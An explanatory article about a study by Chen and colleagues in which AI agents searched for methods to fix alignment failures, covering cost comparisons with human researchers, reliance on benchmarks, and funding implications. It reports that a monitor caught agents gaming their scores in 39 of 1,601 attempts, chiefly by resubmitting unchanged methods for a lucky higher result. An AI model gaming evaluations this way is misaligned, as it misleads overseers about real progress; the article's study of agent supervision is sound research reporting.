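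Chen and colleagues do not treat this as "a direct comparison", because the people could not see their scores and revise their ideas. That matters a great deal because an idea that failed on one benchmark got zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. The researchers see the study as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

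The difference in total price is also smaller than the difference in hourly rates. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. But five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not counting chips for training or the agents that checked their work, while a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. For about the same price, the study produced some 150 tested methods, where a person would have supplied one untested idea. This is a large increase in the number of attempts, but it doesn't make research 97% cheaper.

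The gain depends on having a good test. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Some failures have no benchmark because they are rare or nobody has seen them yet, and those may be the most dangerous. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempt to fix them would be slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Agents also need supervision. The study's monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

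Automating research with AI agents weakens the objection that there are too few researchers to use more funding, but only for problems that people already know how to measure. Funders could spend more on computing and less on salaries for those problems, but they would need to spend more on people who find unknown failures, build realistic tests and check the agents' results.
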